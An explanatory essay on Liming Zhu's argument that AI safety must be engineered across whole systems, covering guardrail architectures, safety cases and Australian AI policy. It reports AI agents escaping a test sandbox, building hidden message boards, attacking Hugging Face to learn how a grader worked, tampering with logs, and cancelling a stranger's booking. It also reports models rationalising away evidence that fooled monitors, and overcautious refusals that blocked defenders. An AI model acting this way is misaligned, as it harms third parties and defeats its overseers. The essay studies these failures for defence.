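# Liming Zhu's view that AI safety must be engineered across the whole system

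## Who Liming Zhu is, and what he means by a system

Liming Zhu is a software engineer and a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. He argues that AI safety is a property of the whole system in which people use AI, including its software, permissions, staff and institutions, and that it cannot depend on the AI model's good behaviour alone. Much AI safety research focuses on training the model to act as people intend. Zhu does not reject such training, but he wants the rest of the system to maintain safety when the training falls short.

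### A software architect's background

Zhu came to AI from software architecture, the part of software engineering that deals with how to divide a large program into components, connect them, and keep the whole working when one breaks. Architects assume that disks will fail and networks will lose messages. A bank still has to show its customers the right balance when that happens, so its architects add copies, checks and ways to undo a transaction. Someone with that training will tend to see an AI model that is right most of the time as one more unreliable component.

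Zhu held several technical lead posts in industry before he took a doctorate in software engineering and taught architecture at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and the University of Sydney, according to his speaker biography in CHASE's *Keynotes* (2023), a software engineering conference page. His staff profile, CSIRO's *Liming Zhu*, lists nine years at NICTA, a national computing research institute, and then, from 2015 to 2025, directing the software division at Data61, CSIRO's data and AI arm. He formerly headed all of Data61 and is a conjoint professor at UNSW alongside his CSIRO post.

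He also chaired Standards Australia's blockchain committee from 2016 to 2024, and he has contributed to international AI standards and to Australia's voluntary AI safety standard. Work on standards tends to encourage a system view, because a standard sets out what an organisation should do and what evidence it should keep, whichever model it has bought.

Zhu advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI that governments initiated at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. A speaker biography from ASPI, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists him as a contributor, which is less precise. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026*, names him as the country's representative on the expert advisory panel. The 2026 edition itself, by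 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that this panel "provided technical feedback only". Zhu's name appears with those of the other panel members in the report's recommended citation, but not in the lists of lead writers, core writers and the writing group.

Zhu was new to the panel. Bronwyn Fox held Australia's seat for the first edition, according to the department's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), and the British government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* still showed Australia as "Awaiting nomination" on 4 July 2025. Zhu held the seat by the October 2025 update, according to the department's *First key update* (2025). The panel endorses no policy, and the writers had full discretion over the text. The report is therefore poor evidence of what Zhu thinks, and his seat is no evidence that the governments behind the panel share his view.

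### The model and the system

An AI model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, data, permissions, people and procedures through which it does its work. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal somebody has given it.

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm receives an invoice from a regular supplier. The letterhead looks right, but a fraudster has changed the bank details. She pastes the invoice into a chat window and asks how much the firm owes and where to send the money. The model misses the fraud and gives her the fraudster's account number. She may or may not notice that the number differs from last month's, but no money moves until she opens the bank's website and types it in.

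Now the firm connects the same model to its mailbox and bank account and instructs it to pay invoices as they arrive. The model makes the same mistake about the same document, but this time it sends a payment. A United Nations University article describes the difference this way: "a chatbot can BE wrong, but an agent can DO something wrong".

The model is the same in both cases. The size of the loss depends on whether the agent may pay an account it has never paid before, whether there is a limit on a single transfer, whether anybody reads the log that evening, and how fast the bank can recall a payment. A better model would help in both cases, since it might spot the altered details. But if the firm tested the model alone on a thousand invoices, it would get the same score for both arrangements, so it could not learn from that score how much it stands to lose.

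*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024), which Xia and Zhu wrote with Qinghua Lu and Zhenchang Xing, makes the same point with a car. The model that recognises objects during parking can perform excellently in tests, and the car may still be unsafe, because parking also takes precise manoeuvring and obstacle avoidance. The paper's second reason for looking beyond the model is "environmental affordances", meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using an outside tool. These differ between deployments, as they do between the bookkeeper's chat window and the paying agent, so a result from one setting may not carry over to another.

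"System" has a narrower and a wider sense in this literature, and Zhu uses both. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, "such as a chat interface". That is software an engineer can run and observe. Zhu's wider sense also includes the bookkeeper, her manager and the firm's rules about who may approve a payment. Zhu calls this a "sociotechnical systems" approach at the end of an August 2026 article in *AI Alignment*.

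The wider use of "system" is closer to how harm happens, but it includes things that automated tests can't check, such as a firm's habits. Xia and Zhu's terminology partly allows for this. They reserve "testing" for executing the model or system and comparing the result with what was expected. "Evaluation" is their broader term, which also covers risk and impact assessments that may involve no execution at all. A claim that a whole system is safe will usually rely on both tests and assessments, and the assessments leave more to judgement.

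### Alignment, guardrails and the lifecycle

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the tendency of an AI to act "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". The definition covers models as well as systems, and Zhu uses the word for both. Most technical work on alignment is at the model level, which means training a model so that its own behaviour matches what people intend. System-level safety aims to keep the whole system's behaviour within acceptable limits, even when the model errs. In the invoice case, model-level alignment would include training the model to flag strange bank details. For system-level safety, the payment software could hold every transfer to a new account until the next morning, whether or not the model flagged it.

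That rule is a guardrail in the engineering sense, a mechanism that checks or limits a system while it runs. Xia and Zhu extend the term to restraints that developers train into a model, but they emphasize guardrails outside it. In another example from driving, a guardrail might respond to the driver's hands leaving the wheel by sounding a warning in one region and starting to slow the car in another. Developers could make that change without retraining anything, which is much of the appeal of external guardrails.

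In Australian policy, the same word refers instead to a practice that an organisation should follow, such as testing a system before release or naming the person who answers for it. The government set up an expert group in early 2024 to advise on "options for AI guardrails in high-risk settings", as GovTech Review's *Government announces AI expert group* (2024) reported. It had in mind obligations of this kind, covering transparency, testing and accountability. An organisational guardrail may require somebody to install a technical one, but the two fail differently. A program that blocks large transfers either runs or does not, while a duty to review the agent's log every week can lapse for months before anyone notices.

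The lifecycle is all the stages an AI system passes through, from design and testing to use, monitoring and retirement. It matters to Zhu because he looks at the whole system, and most of what surrounds a model can change after release. For example, the firm might give its agent access to a second bank account, or the one employee who understood the approval rule might resign. Xia and Zhu therefore match evaluations to stages and to the parties involved at each. These parties include the producer that builds the model, the deployer that puts a system to work, and the "affected entity", which may have had no say in any of it. In the invoice case, the affected entity is the real supplier, who has still not been paid.

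### How the view developed

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) set out the main premise in *AI and Ethics*. They start from a definition of AI as technology that solves problems autonomously, in some cases without explicit human guidance. They reason that writing down every goal, side effect and constraint in advance is therefore "impossible (not simply hard)". They identify this with the value alignment problem, which is how to ensure that a system optimising its stated objective also brings about what people want. They illustrate the problem with a saying: "It never does just what I want, but only what I tell it." They propose supplementing mathematical guarantees with a range of measures for reducing risk, including continued validation and monitoring once a system is in use.

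The argument is sound for what people can specify, but it leaves open how much of the rest a model might learn from examples. People who prioritize the model would challenge it on this point.

In the same chapter, Zhu and colleagues divide the Australian government's eight ethical principles for AI into two groups. They class five, including fairness, privacy, and reliability and safety, with non-functional qualities, which are properties such as speed or security that describe how well a program does its job. Engineers already have methods for designing and checking such qualities. They treat the other three (transparency, contestability and accountability) as matters of governance. They argue that researchers had produced nearly a hundred sets of high-level principles, and algorithms for the few properties that can be defined mathematically, but had paid too little attention to the process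 of building software in between. A year later, Qinghua Lu, Zhu's colleague at Data61, led a paper that extended this criticism, *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*. In it, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) observed that most AI researchers work on algorithms, whereas the difficulties occur across the entire engineering lifecycle and all the components of a system.

Zhu brought this argument to the International Conference on Software Engineering in Melbourne, where he was scheduled to give a plenary keynote, "Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI", on 18 May 2023, according to the programme in ICSE's *Level G* (2023). In the abstract, which CHASE reprints, he complains of "principle-algorithm gaps". A company may have a principle that its software must be fair, and its data scientists may have a formula that measures one kind of fairness, but the company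 may still have no engineering practice that connects the two by settling what the team should build, what it should test and who should look at the result. Zhu claimed that software engineering could supply that connection.

The message was welcome to a hall full of software engineers, but Zhu also argued in the abstract that their field would have to make an uncomfortable shift, from building functions into AI systems to "discovering and managing emerging functions" from them. This is a large concession, because traditional engineering gets much of its assurance from knowing what each part will do. The central part of an AI system, the model, arrives without a complete specification, so the familiar methods do not simply transfer. Zhu also wrote of building "system-level quality and alignment" out of inscrutable models, so he was using the term "alignment" well before it became his main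 subject.

In *Connecting principles and practice*, an article for the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy forum with a business membership, Zhu (2023) makes the case in terms of organisations. He describes responsible AI as continuing work that passes between many parties. A policy unit writes a requirement, an engineering team implements it, and the result goes back for compliance checks and monitoring. Each party depends on the one before. A practice that seems concrete to a board may seem far too abstract to an engineer, and a completed checklist can give a false sense of progress if no rigorous practice supports it. He recommends reusable solutions, or "patterns", that come with a record of their drawbacks, since a measure that reduces one risk may introduce another.

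The article's best example is debt collection. When clerks write the letters by hand, their slowness limits the harm they can do. If they send 1,000 letters a month and get three in every hundred wrong, 30 people receive a demand for money they do not owe. Software that sends 100,000 letters and errs once in a hundred would do better on an accuracy test, but 1,000 people would receive false demands. Whether the change is acceptable depends on the volume and on whether those people can reach somebody who will correct the mistake, and both are facts about the system. Zhu sees scale as one of three features that set AI apart from earlier technology, along with complexity, which makes auditing harder, and autonomy.

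By the following year, Zhu was saying outright that engineers can make progress on safety while models remain imperfect. The abstract of a seminar he gave on 15 May 2024 at the University of Technology Sydney, in UTS's *Responsible AI Engineering* (2024), promises ways of putting principles into practice through measurement, design patterns and an understanding of the whole system, "without necessarily perfecting the underlying AI models". The word "necessarily" makes this much weaker than a claim that model quality does not matter. Xia and Zhu, which appeared a month earlier, also includes model evaluation as a full part of its scheme.

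Between 2023 and 2026, Zhu's subject changed more than his argument did. In the CEDA article, he wrote for executives about organisations that adopt AI, and he worried that responsibilities would fall between departments. Autonomy came third on his list. In 2025 he gave a keynote on "meaningful oversight" and human and organisational agency, and by August 2026, CSIRO's *The decades-old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026) was entirely about autonomous agents and their alignment. The difference shows in the examples. The debt-collection software repeats, many times over, a procedure that an organisation chose. An agent works out the procedure for itself, so the organisation may first learn what the procedure is after the agent has carried it out. By then, the 2021 premise that nobody can specify everything they want had become an argument about what an agent may do when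 its instructions are incomplete.

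## Why Zhu thinks a well-behaved model is not enough

In the August 2026 article on CSIRO's website, Zhu starts with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and lost everything else he valued. People leave things out whenever they say what they want, and a human assistant fills most of the gaps without noticing. Zhu compares an AI agent to a genie, which grants the wish in whatever way it finds.

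Suppose the owner of a firm tells the agent that pays its invoices to pay every supplier on time. She does not tell it to leave the payroll account alone, because it has not occurred to her that anybody would touch it. If money runs short, a clumsy agent will miss the deadline, but a capable one may take the money from payroll, so the same omission does more damage as agents improve. The owner should forbid that transfer, but the next route the agent finds will be one she has not thought of either. Even a clear rule helps only if the agent knows when it applies. An agent told to pay only genuine suppliers will still pay a fraudster if it mistakes the fraudster's invoice for a genuine one.

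Zhu concludes that right conduct depends on context (the agent's situation) and authority (who has permitted what). A model can misjudge both. Nobody can foresee every plan an agent might form, so his approach relies on examining the plan it settles on before that plan takes effect. The bookkeeper can see that a payment goes to a new account without being able to list every way to misdirect one. The checker may be wrong too, so Zhu wants to combine different kinds of evidence, and he lists safeguards that would supply them.

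Zhu's argument does not require a malicious model. It is most persuasive when a very well-trained model lacks a fact about its situation, because more training would not supply that fact. Zhu's evidence consists of a gym-booking agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation and three episodes that the companies involved disclosed in July 2026. Later investigations changed the accounts of two of those episodes in ways that are relevant to the argument.

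### OpenAI's agents and the grader

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a target program and bring back a secret code, called a flag. In Zhu's account, which follows OpenAI's first disclosure, the agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers, and attacked it. Zhu calls this an extreme example of specification gaming, meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI wanted the flag as proof that an agent could exploit the flaw, and copying the flag doesn't prove that.

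In a technical report that August, OpenAI traced the trouble to training runs in May. Agents whose tasks depended on files they could not reach had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had got onto the internet, and an OpenAI team had seen signs of it. In early July the agents' traffic brought the service down. Staff rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

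The attack was also larger than the first account suggested, and its motive was different. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board. But they expected an automated grader to read their activity records and reject any flag they had obtained by a shortcut, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

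The agents' motives are less certain than their number. An AI model sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak, and classified the grader as the main motive for about 60 of them and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely. OpenAI still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Either way, what they did was specification gaming, even if part of the specification existed only in their interpretation of a research paper.

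Zhu's explanation is weaker than his label. He presents the episode as a result of incomplete instructions, but the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, and they broke the rule anyway. One wrote "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and concluded that it should continue. Training seems to have made the agents less inclined to follow the rule. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the interface had no such setting. The agent took administrator control of its environment and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. Such behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

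Zhu has better support for his claim that the agents did not "want power" and sought access and resources only as means to their goal. However, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own score so that others could learn from the result, which an agent pursuing only its assigned task would not do. OpenAI thinks the agents' improvised cooperation came from training them to work in teams.

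The system around the models also failed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its products. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and the improvised message board, and advised that the run could continue.

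### Anthropic's models and the open internet

Zhu's second episode looks like a purer case of missing context. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Three models then broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A harness is the software through which a model acts. If that judgement was right, the episode strongly supports Zhu's view, because the models did what their operators asked, acting on false information, and still caused harm.

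In September Anthropic revised that judgement. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It also regretted inferring what the models believed from what they wrote. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from the systems it contacted, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident the model had this evidence but explained it away, and it clearly concluded that the systems were real at only about 1% of its steps.

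Anthropic then replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 saw stronger signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

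A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. In replays, further proof that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model touched the company's system. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which it did so from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading public pages and similar data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero.

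Zhu names authority and context together, but in these tests telling Opus 4.7 what it was not allowed to do worked far better than telling it where it was. Instructions also became less effective as a run went on. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if it had taken three more turns since. These are small experiments on edited transcripts, and Anthropic used AI models to grade them. If the effect holds, it is a reason Zhu did not offer for putting limits outside the model, since a blocked network connection does not weaken as the conversation gets longer.

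Zhu could not have used the incident that best fits his argument, because Anthropic disclosed it only in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible, and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a third party's machine. A better model would have left that machine alone, but the system around this one also had no working way to let it stop when it tried.

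### The defenders whom the guardrails refused

After the attack, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It asked leading AI models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people preparing one. The company then turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Beijing firm Zhipu AI, according to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*. The programmer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

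This is Zhu's clearest example. A log of an intrusion contains the same text whether a defender or an attacker pastes it in, so even a model that reads it perfectly can't tell who is asking. A model provider could find out by verifying the customer's identity, which is a check in the system around the model. The example also shows a limit of his remedy. An extra layer helps only if it has information the model lacks, and here the guardrail itself failed for lack of context, just as he expects models to fail.

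### Whether a plan is easy to check

Zhu's asymmetry holds well for single actions with an obvious owner. Logging in with a stranger's password is wrong whatever the larger plan. OpenAI offers customers of its coding product a supervisory model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI examined. Anthropic's equivalent would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have refused only 7% of the actions of the third model, an internal research version, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the checker's instructions allowed.

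Long transcripts are much harder to check. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. In six days on site, they spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them. The investigators also already knew that the attack had happened, whereas a supervisory model has to decide whether to allow the next action before it goes ahead.

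A checker may also have no plan to examine. In the Hugging Face attack, no agent submitted a plan for approval. The attack developed over several days from messages among hundreds of agents, and some early steps, such as creating a folder in a package store, would look harmless on their own. Zhu's asymmetry compares one plan with all possible plans, but a checker often has only the next step and must guess where it leads.

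A model's description of what it is doing can also be misleading, and the evidence on this supports the last step of Zhu's argument. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written that it was causing harm. Neither the written reasoning nor the actions alone would have been enough in both cases. Records of actions can mislead too. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had tampered with the record of what they ran, though only in small tests.

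### How far the argument reaches

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sort the failures in these and similar incidents into ten kinds. They place two mainly in the model, specification gaming and deception, and five in the system around it, such as weak permission checks and inadequate monitoring. The other three, including the failure to stop when the evidence changes, involve both. These counts don't show which failures mattered most. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if its partner's test environment had been sealed as intended, and its replays suggest that a model more responsive to the evidence would have stopped, so fixing either the environment or the model might have been enough.

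The attacks are weak evidence for the modest claim that alignment is not sufficient. None of the attacking models behaved well throughout, so the attacks cannot show that a well-behaved model would have done harm. The refusals at Hugging Face are better evidence, as is the general point that some facts about authority never reach the model. There is also a practical reason to accept the claim, which is that even if a perfectly aligned model would be enough, a developer cannot yet be confident of having one. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and a METR report from May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

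The stronger claim, that safety is a property of the system, is true if it means that the outcome depends on both the model and its surroundings. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated its test with the standing instructions and software of its coding product, and the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Changing the model matters too. When Anthropic simulated its own incidents, it recorded severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5 and 31% with the newer Claude Opus 5.

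The evidence does not support the further idea that good engineering can make a system safe regardless of which model it contains. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of the package service that was supposed to limit their access to the internet. Planning for a disk failure does not prepare an architect for this, because a model, unlike a disk, can act against the system's safeguards.

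## How guardrails, evaluation and governance are meant to work together

Because a model can act against a safeguard, an architect will want several safeguards of different kinds, at different points in the agent's work. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) maps those points. Zhu is the last of the paper's four authors, all at Data61. The title borrows an image from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes, and trouble gets through only where the holes line up.

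### Where the guardrails go

The group searched the literature in March 2024 and kept 32 studies. It used them to develop a classification of guardrails and a reference architecture, a general plan that engineers can adapt to their own product. For each guardrail, a designer decides which quality it protects, such as privacy or fairness, and whether it acts on the user's prompt, on intermediate results or on the final result. The designer also decides which artifact it inspects, meaning anything the agent relies on or produces, such as its goal, its plan, its memory or a tool it calls.

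Guardrails need to inspect artifacts because an agent can cause harm that doesn't show in the user's instruction or its final reply, which are all a chatbot filter checks. If an agent pays a forged invoice, for example, the instruction to pay the supplier and the final message reporting the payment are both harmless. The fraudster's account number appears only in the agent's plan and its request to the bank.

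A guardrail's useful actions depend on what it inspects, so the paper matches thirteen actions to their targets. A guardrail on a plan may block it, flag it, change it, postpone it or hand it to a person, among other things. For memory, the list includes isolation, since an attacker may have planted false information there. For a knowledge base, it includes redundancy, so that a second source can stand in for the first. The paper presents these pairings as illustrations.

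Designers also face trade-offs. A hard guardrail allows no exceptions, which suits a legal requirement, while a soft one can adapt to circumstances. Fixed rules are predictable but miss unforeseen cases. A trained model handles new cases better but needs more data and computing power, and combining rules with a model makes a guardrail more complicated to build.

The paper organises design decisions but does not measure whether any of them reduces harm. Shamsujjoha and colleagues did not compare the number of accidents with and without the layers, and they place "operational validation" outside the paper's scope. They write that gaps in one layer are "often covered by another" but give no figure for how often this happens.

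### A place on a gym waitlist

Zhu's everyday example shows what the layers would have to do. Andrew, an Australian who works for a company that sells AI products, had asked his agent to book gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI assistants, and within minutes it found that it could book several weeks ahead, further than the gym meant to allow. According to an ABC News story quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent tried cancelling the place of the first person on the list, and it worked. Andrew, now third, asked the agent to undo this, but it replied, "Bad news — I can't add them back," as Engadget also reported in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

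Zhu and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) both say that Andrew asked the agent to move him up. If Schneier's version is right, Andrew only asked whether it could do so. The difference matters for Zhu's remedy of inspecting the plan, because the agent seems to have removed the stranger while finding out what was possible, before it had proposed a plan.

A supervisory model would therefore have to judge each action, including the experiments. Zhu cites Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the consequences of an action without pursuing goals of its own. It would need information about whose booking was at stake, and the cancellation request might contain only a number. The agent had that information, since it told Andrew that it had tested the flaw on "the person in waitlist position #1". A supervisor with the same view of the waitlist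 would have had a good chance of stopping the request. But it would also add a short delay and a computing charge to every action it checked, and it might refuse to let Andrew cancel a class he had booked for a friend.

A software rule could let the agent cancel only bookings on its user's own list, which is a quick check that requires no judgement. However, somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and Zhu argues that people will not think of every rule they need. A broader rule would permit the agent to view classes and manage Andrew's bookings, and forbid everything else. That would have covered the waitlist even if nobody had foreseen the problem. It would also make the agent less useful, because people want agents partly to find solutions they would not have found themselves.

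The best place for a check was the gym's own server. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the server's software checked whether a customer could make a reservation or join a waitlist, but not whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. An ownership check is an ordinary security control that compares who has logged in with who owns the booking. It would have stopped any agent or person from cancelling someone else's booking, with no noticeable delay. It would wrongly refuse hardly anyone except the gym's receptionist, who would need a separate permission. The server could also have enforced the limit on early bookings, which the gym displayed to human visitors but did not impose on programs.

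But neither Andrew nor the maker of his agent could install that check. The official advice also treats users and service operators separately. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, classed the incident as specification gaming. It told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review what they do. It told organisations that run online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate their users properly.

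Monitoring partly worked, since the agent reported what it had done. But it had given a more useful warning earlier, when it said it could book beyond the gym's limit. Anyone who took that as a sign that the agent would ignore the gym's rules could have paused it before it reached the waitlist. The gym could also have set an alert for one account cancelling another's place, provided its log recorded both accounts. But alerts take staff time, and one that arrives after the cancellation helps the stranger only if somebody can restore the place.

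Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent could not undo the cancellation and cited the booking system's authorisation procedures as the reason. The software apparently checked who was joining a waitlist but not who was removing people from it, so the agent could remove someone but not add them back. A reversible design might hold a cancelled place for ten minutes before passing it on, but the next person would have to wait that long. Andrew's agent could also have followed a rule to ask before doing anything irreversible, but it would have had to know in advance that it couldn't undo the cancellation.

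The remaining safeguard is human approval. Andrew's reaction suggests that he would have refused if the agent had asked, in plain words, whether to remove a stranger, but he might have said yes to "Cancel booking 48213?" He also stood to gain from the change he would have been approving. Data & Society (2026), announcing a study of how people oversee agents, says approval prompts work only when users can recognise a mistake and step in before its effects spread. An employee also may genuinely review 10 decisions a day but cannot review 10,000, as a commentary on Singapore Law Watch points out. Zhu therefore reserves approval for "critical steps", but somebody has to decide which steps are critical, and few people would probably include a change to a gym waitlist.

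### From testing to a safety case

Testing the model alone would probably have missed all this, because a good model will answer no when asked whether one customer may cancel another's place. To test the system, somebody would have to build a copy of the booking site that lacks the same check and connect the agent to it. The tester would ask the agent for a better place on the waitlist, then see whether anyone else had been removed. They would repeat the test with different permissions, and with the supervisory model on and off.

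Xia and Zhu use the term "system capability evaluation" for assessing how tools, guardrails and users change what a system can do, compared with the model by itself. For general-purpose AI they recommend starting with benchmarks, which allow comparison with other systems, and then red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They also distinguish accuracy from correctness. A translation model is accurate if its translations are faithful, while the translation software is correct if the whole program works as it should.

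The framework has gaps in areas that matter for the gym case. It assesses guardrails by how well they generalise, how easily a deployer can adapt them, whether people can understand them, and whether they follow standards. It deliberately excludes effectiveness, so a guardrail could meet all four criteria and catch nothing. It also leaves out the integration of AI with ordinary software, which the paper describes as "critical".

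The framework's list of responsible parties has a similar gap. The firm that wrote the gym's booking software could have made the cheapest and most reliable fix, but because it supplied no AI, it would appear on the list only as an affected entity, if at all.

Testing before release cannot cover everything an agent will meet, so in the Data61 designs evaluation continues after release. The architecture described by Shamsujjoha and colleagues includes a layer that logs what the agent did, which guardrails acted, the time and the model version. These records can activate further guardrails while the agent runs. They can also serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

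*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method. It builds each safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. For the gym agent, the claim might be that it never alters another customer's booking. The argument might be that every cancellation passes through a rule that checks it against the user's own bookings. The evidence would include the rule's code, the test results from the copied site and the logs from the first month of use. Setting the case out this way makes its weak points easier to find. If the agent can also reach the booking site through a web browser, cancellations could bypass the rule, and the argument fails even though all the evidence is true.

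Traditional safety cases assume that a design is fixed and behaves predictably. But AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and the supplier may update the model without telling the firms that built products on it. These unannounced updates are a good argument for Zhu's approach, although the paper does not make it. The evidence that the gym's server checks ownership still holds after the model changes, while earlier tests of the agent go out of date.

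There may also be no agreed right answer to test a system against. Developers then tend to argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces, though that may never have been certified either. Lee and colleagues accept that this weakens the argument. The comparison can also ignore scale, which was the problem with the debt-collection software.

Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government system for evaluating tenders. They also describe three tools: a builder that updates the case after each round of testing, a validator that government bodies or accredited outsiders would use to check the case, and a registry of approved versions. An auditor could use the registry to trace what had changed between two versions of the same system.

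### Who has to do what

These methods have no effect until an organisation makes someone responsible for carrying them out. The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, by Qinghua Lu, Zhu and four co-authors, addresses this by collecting reusable practices from research and industry. It groups them into governance patterns for regulators, organisations and teams, process patterns for developers, and product patterns for the software. One product pattern is the "ethical black box", a recorder for AI systems modelled on the flight recorder. A team that has already identified its problem can use the catalogue to find a remedy.

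A team that has not yet identified its problem could start with the Responsible AI Question Bank, by Lee, Zhu and other CSIRO researchers. It links broad questions about risk to more detailed ones, so that executives and engineers work on the same assessment. A manager might ask whether people can overrule an agent, and an engineer would then have to list what the agent can do without approval. Like any questionnaire, it records what an organisation believes about its system, which may be wrong. For example, the makers of the gym's software presumably believed that customers could cancel only their own bookings.

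Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 set out such practices as ten guardrails, in the policy sense. Under them, an organisation should assign accountability, manage risk, protect its systems and data, test and monitor, keep people in control, tell users when AI is involved, let affected people challenge outcomes, share information along the supply chain, keep records and consult stakeholders. Most of these concern the system and the people around it. The right to challenge an outcome would have been the most useful to the stranger on the waitlist, but the standard is for organisations, and Andrew was a private individual using a personal assistant.

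AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* reported that the government published a proposals paper at the same time, with ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and three ways of putting them into law. Nine closely matched the voluntary guardrails. The tenth required organisations to demonstrate compliance, whereas the tenth voluntary guardrail asked them to consult stakeholders. The consultation closed on 4 October 2024 (Minister for Industry and Science, 2024), but the proposals did not become law. In October 2025 the government's National AI Centre condensed the voluntary guardrails into six practices in its Guidance for AI Adoption.

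The government also set up an AI Safety Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes its role as testing AI, sharing information about risks and advising existing regulators. Zhu says CSIRO works with the institute on supervising AI systems that may themselves be wrong.

CSIRO had hosted the National AI Centre until mid-2024, when the centre moved to the industry department. Zhu's CSIRO biography credits him with contributing to Australia's "AI safety standards and guidance", without naming a document or a role. He is therefore a contributor, and should not be called the author of the ten guardrails or the six practices.

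In July 2026 the government announced mandatory Australian AI Standards, which the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes as a reversal of the earlier policy. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft the standards, and the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. In the speech announcing the standards, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security" to foreign monopolies. Zhu made a similar point a few weeks later, when he argued that organisations and countries may need to govern supervisory AI themselves instead of leaving it to an overseas provider.

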